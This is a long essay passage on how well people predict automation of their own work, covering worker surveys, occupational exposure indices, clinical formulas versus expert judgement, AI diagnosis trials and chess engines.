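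In *The Exceptionalism Trap*, the writer Tim Requarth finds people in every profession who claim that their own work is safe from AI, and Andreessen is his opening example. A financial blog says accountants are safe because AI lacks intuition and empathy. A lawyer says it lacks the wisdom and maturity of a judge, and the president of a screenwriters' union says it has no lived experience to write from. Requarth thinks people make these claims to protect their identity, because it is painful to admit that a machine could have a skill they spent decades on. He also thinks the claims divide workers, because each profession says it is safe in a way its neighbours are not. Oncologists, for example, say they treat people while radiologists only analyse images.

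Requarth thinks it is more useful to ask what human needs a person meets by doing the work, even if a machine could do it, though he doesn't deny that professions have distinctive skills. For example, a patient may want a person in the room when the results arrive, however good the machine's diagnosis is.

A motive for holding a belief doesn't make the belief false, and one of Requarth's readers suggests, more kindly, that people may know their own field well enough to see where AI fails, but overrate it in other fields because they can't spot its mistakes there. Benedict Evans reports in *Predicting AI job exposure* that Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, makes the same point and compares it to "Gell-Mann amnesia", the tendency of readers to notice a newspaper's errors about their own subject and then trust its other pages. Someone who sees an AI produce slides may conclude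 that consultants are no longer needed, though slides are not the main thing clients pay consultants for.

Contrary to what this explanation predicts, *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility* (Heß and Miano, 2026) found that workers judged other occupations poorly and their own even worse. Heß and Miano asked 4,506 full-time German workers what share of the tasks in their own and some related occupations machines could do, and compared the answers with expert ratings. Where the experts' figure was ten percentage points higher, workers' estimates were on average only 1.9 points higher for other occupations and 0.9 points higher for their own.

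*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) compared workers' guesses about how automatable their occupations were with scores from the Job-Futuromat, a German government tool. An occupation's score is the share of its core tasks that experts judge existing technology could do without human help. Of 3,012 employed Germans surveyed in 2022, 67.5% guessed too low for their own occupation and 21.4% guessed too high. Among workers in occupations that scored below 50%, the median guess was 20% and the median score was 25%. Among workers in higher-scoring occupations, the median guess was 30% and the median score was 75%.

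These studies count against the idea that insiders are better judges of whether their work can be automated, but only as far as the expert scores are right. The scores give every core task equal weight and measure only technical feasibility. The Job-Futuromat rates the work of German tax clerks as 100% automatable, yet employers have struggled for years to hire them.

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 German tax practices, and 97.7% of respondents rated tax advisers as less automatable than their official score of 62%. Nearly all respondents were tax advisers, so self-interest may have lowered these ratings, but 99.3% also guessed too low for their clerks. The clerks' official score is 100%, so no guess could have been too high. After seeing the official scores for four tax occupations, respondents raised their estimates by 13.1 points for clerks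 and 9.1 for advisers. This modest difference may partly reflect the clerks' higher official score.

A profession's confidence that its work is safe from machines is weak evidence that it is, because people in highly automatable occupations are almost as confident as people in other occupations. Professionals know better than outsiders where today's machines fail, but predicting that machines will keep failing requires an understanding of how they improve, and long experience in law or medicine helps little with that. Clinicians were already objecting to statistical formulas in the 1950s. Outsiders can make the opposite mistake and expect automation too soon, as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton did in 2016 when he predicted that machines would soon replace radiologists.

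Professionals' confidence can also change fast. In the Boston survey of December 2024, no respondent with a doctorate or professional degree worried about losing their job to AI. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and 11% of those with professional degrees did, though these are small groups in a panel of about 1,300.

Slow feedback may still make Andreessen right about venture capital, though he didn't give that reason. But it makes picking investments harder to automate, and that is the part he is willing to concede to machines.

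### Routine and non-routine tasks

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the most influential account of what computers can do at work in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a programmer could write down the rules for doing it. A task was non-routine if people could do it but nobody could state the rules. They also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, and predicted a different effect of computers in each of the four cells:

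| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Calculation, record-keeping, a bank teller's work: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers help people |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning buildings, driving a truck: computers make little difference |

The model fit the recent past well. Industries that adopted computers faster shifted more labour from routine tasks to non-routine cognitive ones. Autor, Levy and Murnane calculated that such shifts could account for about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

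As a forecast, though, the model depended on programmers having to supply the rules. That assumption seemed natural in 2004, when Levy and Murnane published *The New Division of Labor*. They described a driver turning left across oncoming traffic, who has to judge the speed of the approaching cars while watching for signals, pedestrians and parked vehicles. They found it hard to imagine anybody discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. A race for driverless vehicles that DARPA held in the Mojave Desert that spring seemed to support them. The best entrant covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140, and the course had no traffic.

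Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that by November 2026 the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, were giving more than half a million rides a week in American cities. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down everything a driver knows, but engineers instead trained much of the system on examples of driving. This is another case of what the Susskinds call the AI fallacy.

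Machines still cannot handle some driving. In the same month, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, which an experienced human driver would have understood. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

Machines have taken over the other non-routine tasks to varying degrees. Autor, Levy and Murnane used reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an everyday example of a task without rules, and banks now use machines for most of it. Software also writes legal documents and suggests diagnoses, though how well it does so has to be judged separately for each profession. Robots clean some open floors, but people still do most of the cleaning in office buildings, where furniture gets moved and every desk is different.

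### Frey and Osborne's three bottlenecks

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, argued that computers could take over tasks even if nobody wrote the rules for them, because machines were already learning from data. It counted driving among these tasks. It also named three bottlenecks to automation, which were human abilities that engineers still could not reproduce: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

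With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine ratings of each occupation, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. Those with a probability of automation above 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do this work within a decade or two, but did not predict how many of the jobs would disappear.

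The 47% estimate depends heavily on rating whole occupations. Lergetporer and colleagues contrast it with a 2016 estimate by Melanie Arntz and two co-authors, who looked at the tasks in individual jobs and put about 9% of American jobs above the same threshold. People with the same job title do different tasks. For example, a bookkeeper who spends half the week talking to clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures.

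Thirteen years on, manipulation has held up best as a bottleneck to automation. The hardest movements for machines are often those that people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. If anything, Frey and Osborne underestimated how much the need for manipulation protects a job. They gave roofers a 90% probability of automation, presumably because the job scores low on originality and persuasion, but people still lay almost all roofs.

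The claim that creative work was safe has held up worst. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at about 4% for writers and authors and about 8% for graphic designers. By March 2026, 28% of Americans had used AI to write something for them and 24% had used it to create images, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Katya, the content-marketing writer who lost her work to AI, belonged to one of the occupations Frey and Osborne rated safest. Her case is weak evidence about novelists, but Frey and Osborne gave a single probability for all writers and authors.

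Machines can now do some work that requires social intelligence, but people often don't want them to do it alone or be in charge. Fortune reports that Klarna, a payments company, says its chatbot does the work of 700 customer service agents, and in Quinnipiac's poll 15% of Americans had used AI for personal advice. Yet 80% would refuse a job in which an AI program supervised them. Asked to imagine an AI proven to be more accurate than people at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted a human involved. Preferences like these can protect work that a machine does well, so Requarth's question about human needs is worth asking. But they may weaken if the human version costs much more.

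Later indices of which jobs are exposed to automation disagree with each other. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found that indices from before language models are hardly related to those made since. Even two well-known earlier indices, one based on the wording of patents and the other on AI benchmarks, had a correlation of only 0.31. Schaal's explanation is that most indices start from what machines can do at the time.

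Schaal's own index uses features of the work itself, in the hope that its ranking will stay valid as AI improves. He had language models score about 19,000 tasks on how much people differ in their ability to do them, how much tacit knowledge they take, how much data exists to learn from, and how much of a head start the human brain has. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Frey and Osborne also intended their bottlenecks to apply beyond the machines of their day, but one of them stopped holding after about ten years.

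### Accountants and bank tellers

Even a correct list of automatable tasks can lead to wrong predictions about jobs. Evans, a technology analyst, asked in 2026 whether current methods of measuring exposure to AI would have worked on earlier technologies. His clearest case is accounting, which companies automated for a century with calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes, spreadsheets and online software while the number of accountants kept rising. In the late 1970s accountants used VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program, to finish month-long projects in a few days. Frey and Osborne nevertheless gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation.

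Evans offers several reasons for the growth. New regulations created extra accounting work, which had nothing to do with computers. Cheaper analysis also led clients to order more of it. A simple calculation shows when that is enough to save jobs. Suppose a piece of work takes $h$ hours, its price is proportional to those hours, and demand has a constant price elasticity $\varepsilon$, so that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about $\varepsilon$%. The total hours of work $H$ are then

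$$H \propto h \cdot h^{-\varepsilon} = h^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If software halves the hours per piece and $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, total hours rise by 41%. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, they fall by 29%. The task's exposure is the same in both cases, and a list of tasks contains no information about $\varepsilon$.

The work also changed while the job title stayed the same. Accountants today do analyses that nobody would have paid for in 1970. Sometimes only the title changes. For a time, the American census listed the job of "billing, posting and calculating machine operator", and Evans suspects that many of these people were stock clerks before the title appeared and again after it vanished.

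Other occupations suffered even though their tasks had hardly changed. The internet didn't alter what makes a good journalist, but it destroyed the local monopoly on classified advertising that paid journalists' salaries. Taxi drivers also lost out, well before driverless cars. In the 2000s people in the mobile phone industry talked constantly about location data, but Evans, who worked in it, recalls nobody seeing a threat to taxis. Uber then used that data to let almost anyone with a car compete with taxi drivers, and licences that had cost up to a million dollars lost most of their value.

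Evans concludes that predicting exposure job by job is mostly impossible. But he chose examples where forecasters did badly, and he doesn't count the cases where an exposure list would have been right. Predictions look more accurate on average than he allows. Brüll and colleagues cite German research in which occupations with more automatable tasks tended to grow more slowly, with exceptions. Exposure scores seem to provide some information about large groups of occupations but very little about any single one.

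Bank tellers show how much a judgment about whether work is safe from machines can depend on when it is made. Autor, Levy and Murnane used tellers as an example of routine work, when cash machines had already been doing part of that work for three decades. James Bessen found that the average urban branch in the United States went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But smaller branches were cheaper to run, and deregulation made it easier to open them, so banks opened 43% more. The two changes nearly cancelled out (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), and the remaining tellers spent more of their time selling and advising. Around 2010 the country had over half a million tellers, slightly more than in 1980.

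Customers then moved to online and mobile banking, banks closed branches, and by 2023 the number of tellers had fallen to roughly 350,000. Economists who tell the story as proof that automation need not eliminate jobs often end it before this decline. Cash machines had replaced some of what tellers did in the branch, but banking apps removed most customers' reason to go there. Somebody who became a teller in 1985 could have worked for 25 years without seeing the occupation shrink, but about a third of the jobs disappeared in little more than a decade after 2010.

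## Clinicians and diagnosis

Comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas predate the use of computers in diagnosis. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising psychotherapist, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula combines the facts into a score. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, on matters such as success in training and recovery from mental illness, and in nearly all of them the formula predicted at least as well as the expert.

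Half a century of further studies supported his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons from health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in only 6% to 16%, while about half were near-ties. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview. Even when the two are tied, the formula has a practical advantage because it costs almost nothing to run.

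### Why adding up works

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and bad at combining them. In one of his examples, doctors recorded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated how severe the disease was. The ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

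Statisticians normally choose a formula's weights to fit past cases as closely as possible. Dawes instead gave every fact the same weight, or a random weight with the right sign, and compared the formulas' predictions with people's judgements. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
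|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by clinical psychologists | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings, by the admissions committee | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

The judges in the two middle rows were students themselves, and the committee's figure rests on only 23 cases. The psychologists were the real experts. Only 5 of the 29 beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula.

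Suppose a hospital uses this method to predict which of three patients with pneumonia is most likely to need intensive care. Age, breathing rate and blood oxygen come in different units, so the hospital first standardizes them by subtracting the ward average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. It then reverses the sign of the oxygen value, because lower oxygen means greater danger, and adds the three values to get each patient's score.

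| | Age | Breaths per minute | Blood oxygen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward average (standard deviation) | 65 (15) | 22 (5) | 93% (3) | |
| Patient A | 80 → +1.0 | 17 → −1.0 | 93% → 0 | 0.0 |
| Patient B | 59 → −0.4 | 32 → +2.0 | 90% → +1.0 | 2.6 |
| Patient C | 71 → +0.4 | 30 → +1.6 | 87% → +2.0 | 4.0 |

Patient C comes first and Patient A, the oldest, comes last. Doubling the weight on any one of the three facts leaves the order unchanged, which is why crude weights do so little harm. Suppose $M$ standardized facts have an average correlation of $v$ with the outcome and of $r$ with one another. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is then

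$$R = \frac{v\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{1+(M-1)\,r}}$$

If four facts each have a correlation of $v = 0.3$ with the outcome and $r = 0.2$ with one another, their sum has a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome. The method requires that the outcome move in only one direction as each fact increases. Blood pressure is dangerous when it is very high or very low, so somebody who knows medicine has to recode it as distance from normal before adding it to the sum.

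These formulas show that expert judgement can lose to a machine, but they are poor evidence for the bitter lesson. They use almost no computation, and people supply all the knowledge of what to measure.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data. In the pneumonia example, Patient A might be taking a drug that suppresses the immune system, and a doctor who knew this would be right to worry about him despite his score of zero.

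Few clinicians dispute that such cases exist, and neither did Meehl. The difficulty is that clinicians see too many of them. Suppose a formula is right in a share $a$ of cases. A clinician who reviews its answers spoils a fraction $d$ of the right ones and corrects a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is $a(1-d) + (1-a)c$, which beats the formula alone only if

$$\frac{c}{d} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

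If a formula is right 60% of the time, a clinician who overrides it breaks even on accuracy when the share of its wrong answers they correct is 1.5 times the share of its right answers they spoil. The required ratio rises to 4 when the formula is right 80% of the time, and to 9 at 90%. Overriding therefore gets harder to justify as the formula improves, even if the clinician's skill stays the same.

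A 1984 study by Leli and Filskov compared clinicians with a formula at diagnosing progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. The formula was right in 83% of new cases, and clinicians who saw only the test results were right in about 60%. Clinicians who also saw the formula's answer improved to 68% if they were inexperienced and 75% if they were experienced, so both groups would have done better by always accepting the formula's answer. Dawes knew of no study in which clinicians beat a formula when both had the same codable facts. Clinicians can improve on a formula when they really have extra information, but such cases seem to be much rarer than clinicians think.

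People forgive a formula's errors less easily than a colleague's. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, although Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better.

### MYCIN

Dawes's formulas left experts to choose the facts. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University tried to write down the experts' reasoning as well, in a program called MYCIN. It advised on antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections, using about 500 if-then rules obtained from specialists. Under one rule, a bacterium was probably a streptococcus if it was round, grew in chains and took up a particular stain. Each rule had a number for how strongly it supported its conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths $x$ and $y$, MYCIN combined them as $x + y(1-x)$, so 0.7 and 0.4 gave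 0.82.

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. For each patient they collected ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a specialist in training, a junior doctor, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written which.

| Author of the prescription | Ratings of "acceptable" |
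|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% |
| Doctors who treated the patient | 57.5% |
| Medical student | 30% |

The evaluation used only ten cases, and MYCIN led the best specialist by just two ratings out of eighty. The specialists' low scores also suggest that experts disagreed about what good treatment was. But the program was at least competitive with the people whose knowledge it contained.

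No hospital ever used the program to treat patients. A consultation took up to half an hour of typing answers to its questions, at a terminal connected to a university research computer that had no access to the hospital's records. The program covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor first had to determine that the patient had one of them. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice killed someone.

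Writing down more medical knowledge for programs to use was very slow. Specialists could explain a particular decision more easily than they could state a general rule, and each new rule could interfere with existing ones. For a program that covers 500 diseases and 1,000 possible findings, somebody has to consider half a million pairs, as well as findings that matter only in combination. INTERNIST-I, built at the University of Pittsburgh around the knowledge of one eminent physician, took about fifteen person-years to cover some 500 diseases. In 1982 its developers tested it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It missed 18 of the 43 confirmed diagnoses, while the hospital's clinicians missed 15 and the experts who discussed the cases in print missed 8. Programs based on probabilities had the same problem. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani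 et al., 2025) reports that several reached expert level in narrow fields such as kidney disease, but needed detailed figures from experts on how often each disease produces each finding.

This fits Sutton's account well. Built-in knowledge worked in a small field but then stopped scaling, because every extension needed more hours from a specialist.

### Hard cases from a medical journal

Language models learned medicine from text, so nobody had to interview a specialist about 500 diseases. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested them on 304 cases from the same journal whose cases had proved too hard for INTERNIST-I. Earlier tests usually gave the model the whole case at once. In this one, the doctor or AI started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask questions, order tests and decide when to stop. A second language model held the case file and revealed a finding only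 in response to a specific request. If someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the second model made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

Microsoft also built an "orchestrator", in which one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. The comparison group was 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience.

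| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with orchestrator, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several orchestrated panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. However, the AI systems did slightly better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the AI scores.

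The orchestrator helped in the case of a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. Alone, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestrator, it considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795 in total.

Physicians helped design the orchestrator, so it is a small return to built-in expertise. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models, with the largest gains for weak ones. For o3, the single-panel version's 3.3-point gain was not statistically significant, but its cost saving was. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 raised accuracy by 29 points, so the better general model improved accuracy far more than the doctors' advice on how to organize it.

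The doctors worked under severe handicaps. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources, partly because the answers were online. They also could not consult a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, as a generalist normally would with such a case. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The best of them got 41% right, about twice the average but still below GPT-4o.

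In June 2025 King and Nori, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that Microsoft's AI tool had a success rate "more than four times higher" than the doctors'. By October 2026 the advertised advantage had shrunk to more than twice the accuracy of general physicians (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). These ratios depend as much on the doctors' performance as on the AI's. If the AI is right 80% of the time, raising the doctors' score from 20% to 40% cuts the ratio from four to two.

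The test has a more serious limitation as a guide to ordinary medicine. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with a certain complaint has a rare disease, and an AI detects it in 85% of those who have it but also suspects it in 5% of the others. It will raise nearly 60 false alarms for every true one, and each may lead to a scan or a biopsy.

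### Emergency patients in Boston

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 came closer to everyday practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). M3 Global Research identifies the model as o1-preview and says there were 76 patients.

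Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports the study's main result, that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The difference is about nine patients, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. But the records came from ordinary emergency patients, not cases chosen to be instructive, and the model also did well against doctors on the study's other tests of reasoning. The model was already old by then, as OpenAI had released it in September 2024.

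The AI worked only from what staff had written down after they had talked to the patient, taken the blood pressure and decided what was worth recording. In *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates advises clinicians to treat such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

### Doctors who use AI

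A model's second opinion helps doctors only if they know when to accept it. In a 2024 randomized trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of the doctors use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said that doctors tended to disregard GPT-4's answers when they conflicted with their own. His co-author Jonathan Chen said that only a fraction of the doctors had realized they could paste in the whole case.

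The same group had a better result in 2025, in a trial of 92 doctors who had to decide on treatment and next steps. GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, to the level of the model alone. Such decisions often have several defensible answers, so a doctor may lose less by departing from the model's advice. In both trials, doctors using the AI did not do measurably better than the AI alone.

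Doctors can also trust a machine too much. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' unaided diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Advice from a sound AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. The clinicians did little better when they were shown which part of the chest X-ray the biased model had relied on, even though this explanation was often plainly absurd.

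Clinicians reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, and the inequality for broken legs explains why a clinician working with a strong model tends to do worse than the model alone. More training in how to use AI may help, but a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad cannot meet the ratio that the inequality requires. Reviews of the whole field point to modest gains. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a large meta-analysis in which language models improved diagnostic accuracy by much less than the industry's publicity suggests.

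Evidence from working clinics is thinner. *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not change their accuracy. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool that medical workers in Nairobi have used to check their notes. OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health published an early analysis of this tool in 2025, covering 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. There was no reliable difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the diagnosis, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way.

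The Nairobi arrangement leaves the clinician in charge, and the AI issues a warning only when it detects a possible mistake. This fits into a working day more easily than MYCIN's half-hour of questions. It also lets the clinician use information the AI lacks, but the clinician may dismiss a correct warning.

### Clinicians' objections since 1954

Dawes collected the objections he had met in three years of writing and speaking in favour of such formulas, and several have returned in the debate about AI. A university vice-president told him that his research proved only that he had used poor judges. This was a weak objection to the old formulas, because nobody produced better judges. It is a stronger objection to Microsoft's test, which deliberately gave generalists cases that belong with specialists. The experts who discussed the journal's cases in 1982 did much better than the hospital's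 clinicians, so a panel of specialists would probably narrow the gap. But each patient would then need the right specialist, and choosing one already requires part of the diagnosis.

Another colleague told Dawes that "you can't systemize human judgment." MYCIN had largely disproved this for one small field by 1979, and language models have since disproved it for most diagnosis from written records.

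Critics also complained that a correlation treats all mistakes alike. Dawes dismissed this because they never said how bad each kind of mistake was. The complaint is sound in diagnosis, where sending home a patient with meningitis is far worse than testing one who turns out to have flu. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they make each mistake. Nori and colleagues counted the price of tests, but they acknowledge that a system used in practice would also have to weigh risk, discomfort and delay.

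The objection to formulas that has lasted best is that they cannot decide what information to look for. Dawes accepted this, and for decades it left clinicians an essential part of the work. Language models now do some of that work, since they can read free text and choose the next question. The patient with the hand sanitizer was a broken-leg case, in which an unusual fact overrides the standard prediction, and the model's questions uncovered that fact. Clinicians are still needed for the part that depends on tacit knowledge, such as how an abdomen feels under the hand.

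Dawes's critics also suspected that experts would do better at predicting outcomes in the distant future. He replied, correctly, that they had no evidence, but there is still little evidence either way. The 2025 and 2026 tests of diagnostic systems mostly compare a system's answer with a diagnosis already on file. Finding out whether the patient was better off a year later takes more time and money, and nobody has yet done it for most of these systems.

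## Chess players and mathematicians

A game of chess has an undisputed result within hours, and a computer can check a fully written-out mathematical proof step by step. Developers in both fields can therefore quickly learn whether a machine's work is right, while in medicine they may wait years. Machines overtook the best chess players long ago, and in 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

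### When human help stopped working in chess

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, a person who knew when to distrust a chess engine could still improve on its play, because engines misjudged quiet positions and long-term plans. Kasparov tried playing with an engine's help in León in 1998, in a match where he and Veselin Topalov each had a computer at the board. They tied 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before.

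The most famous success of such teams came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included grandmasters with engines and the team behind Hydra, a chess supercomputer that beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading players, 5½–½ that summer. Two American club players, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. They were good at getting their engines to analyze the important positions deeply. Kasparov later wrote that weak players with machines and a good process had proved better than both a strong computer and strong players with machines and a worse process.

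The evidence on when human help stopped being useful in chess comes from tournaments, because nobody ran a controlled experiment. In 2014 Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that human-machine teams had won 53 games in that year's Freestyle Battle and engines alone had won 42. The totals leave out draws and the number of games each side played, but the teams' lead was no longer large. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had made such teams a central example in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, was already asking on his blog whether their advantage was about to end.

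Later evidence comes mainly from correspondence chess, in which players may consult engines and have days for each move. In recent world championship finals, nearly every game has been a draw. If diligent players could still find better moves than their engines, they should win more often. But perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so human help might still improve play without changing the results. The record shows only roughly when human help became undetectable, between about 2014 and the early 2020s, or about 17 to 25 years after Deep Blue's victory.

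The rule for overriding a diagnostic formula explains why human helpers could start to do more harm than good as chess engines improved, even if the helpers were as skilled as ever. If an engine's move is sound in 99.9% of positions, helpers break even only if they correct its bad moves at 999 times the rate at which they spoil its good ones.

### Self-play and designed search

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning, with the result of each game as the reward. For any position, its neural network estimates the final result and gives each legal move $a$ a probability $P(a)$ of being worth playing. During training, the program explored 800 lines of play before each move. At every step in a line, it followed the move with the highest value of

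$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result the search has found so far for move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried.

After each game, training pushed the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had explored most, and its estimates towards the actual result. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network's first guess, the network had a slightly stronger player to learn from. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, it won 155 and lost 6.

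Stockfish has since become much stronger by adopting half of this approach. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and they later deleted the hand-written evaluation rules. But they kept their designed search, which uses alpha–beta pruning to abandon a line as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an option already found. With $b$ legal moves in each position and a depth of $d$ moves, a full search examines $b^d$ final positions. Pruning can reduce this to about $2b^{d/2}$ if the search tries the best moves first. For 35 legal moves and a depth of eight, this is about 3 million positions instead of 2.3 trillion.

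Chess engines need search because a single capture can overturn an evaluation made without looking ahead. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to choose moves without searching. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people, but engines that search remained stronger. Sutton counts search as a general method, so this result supports his argument. Stockfish's many shortcuts for skipping unpromising moves fit his account less well, because programmers invented them. However, the programmers use computation to choose which shortcuts to keep, accepting only those that pass a test over thousands of games.

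### Why professional play survived

Spectators pay to watch people compete, so professional chess survived after a phone could beat the world champion. Tournament rules ban engines during play. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and engines probably helped, because a bar beside the board now lets beginners see which side is winning. Computers did eliminate some expert work. Players used to adjourn long games overnight and analyse them with assistants, but organizers dropped the practice once an engine could do the analysis.

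Professional Go survived too, and the players improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for decades, then rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more new moves. Since an AI program scored the moves, players could raise their scores by memorizing openings that AI programs favour. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues did find the largest improvement early in the game, where memorizing helps most. Professionals remained much weaker than the machines, and Lee retired in 2019, calling AI an entity that cannot be defeated.

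Few professions besides chess earn money from people watching a contest. Patients go to a doctor for the right diagnosis, so the survival of professional chess is weak evidence that medicine will survive as a human profession.

### A referee for mathematics

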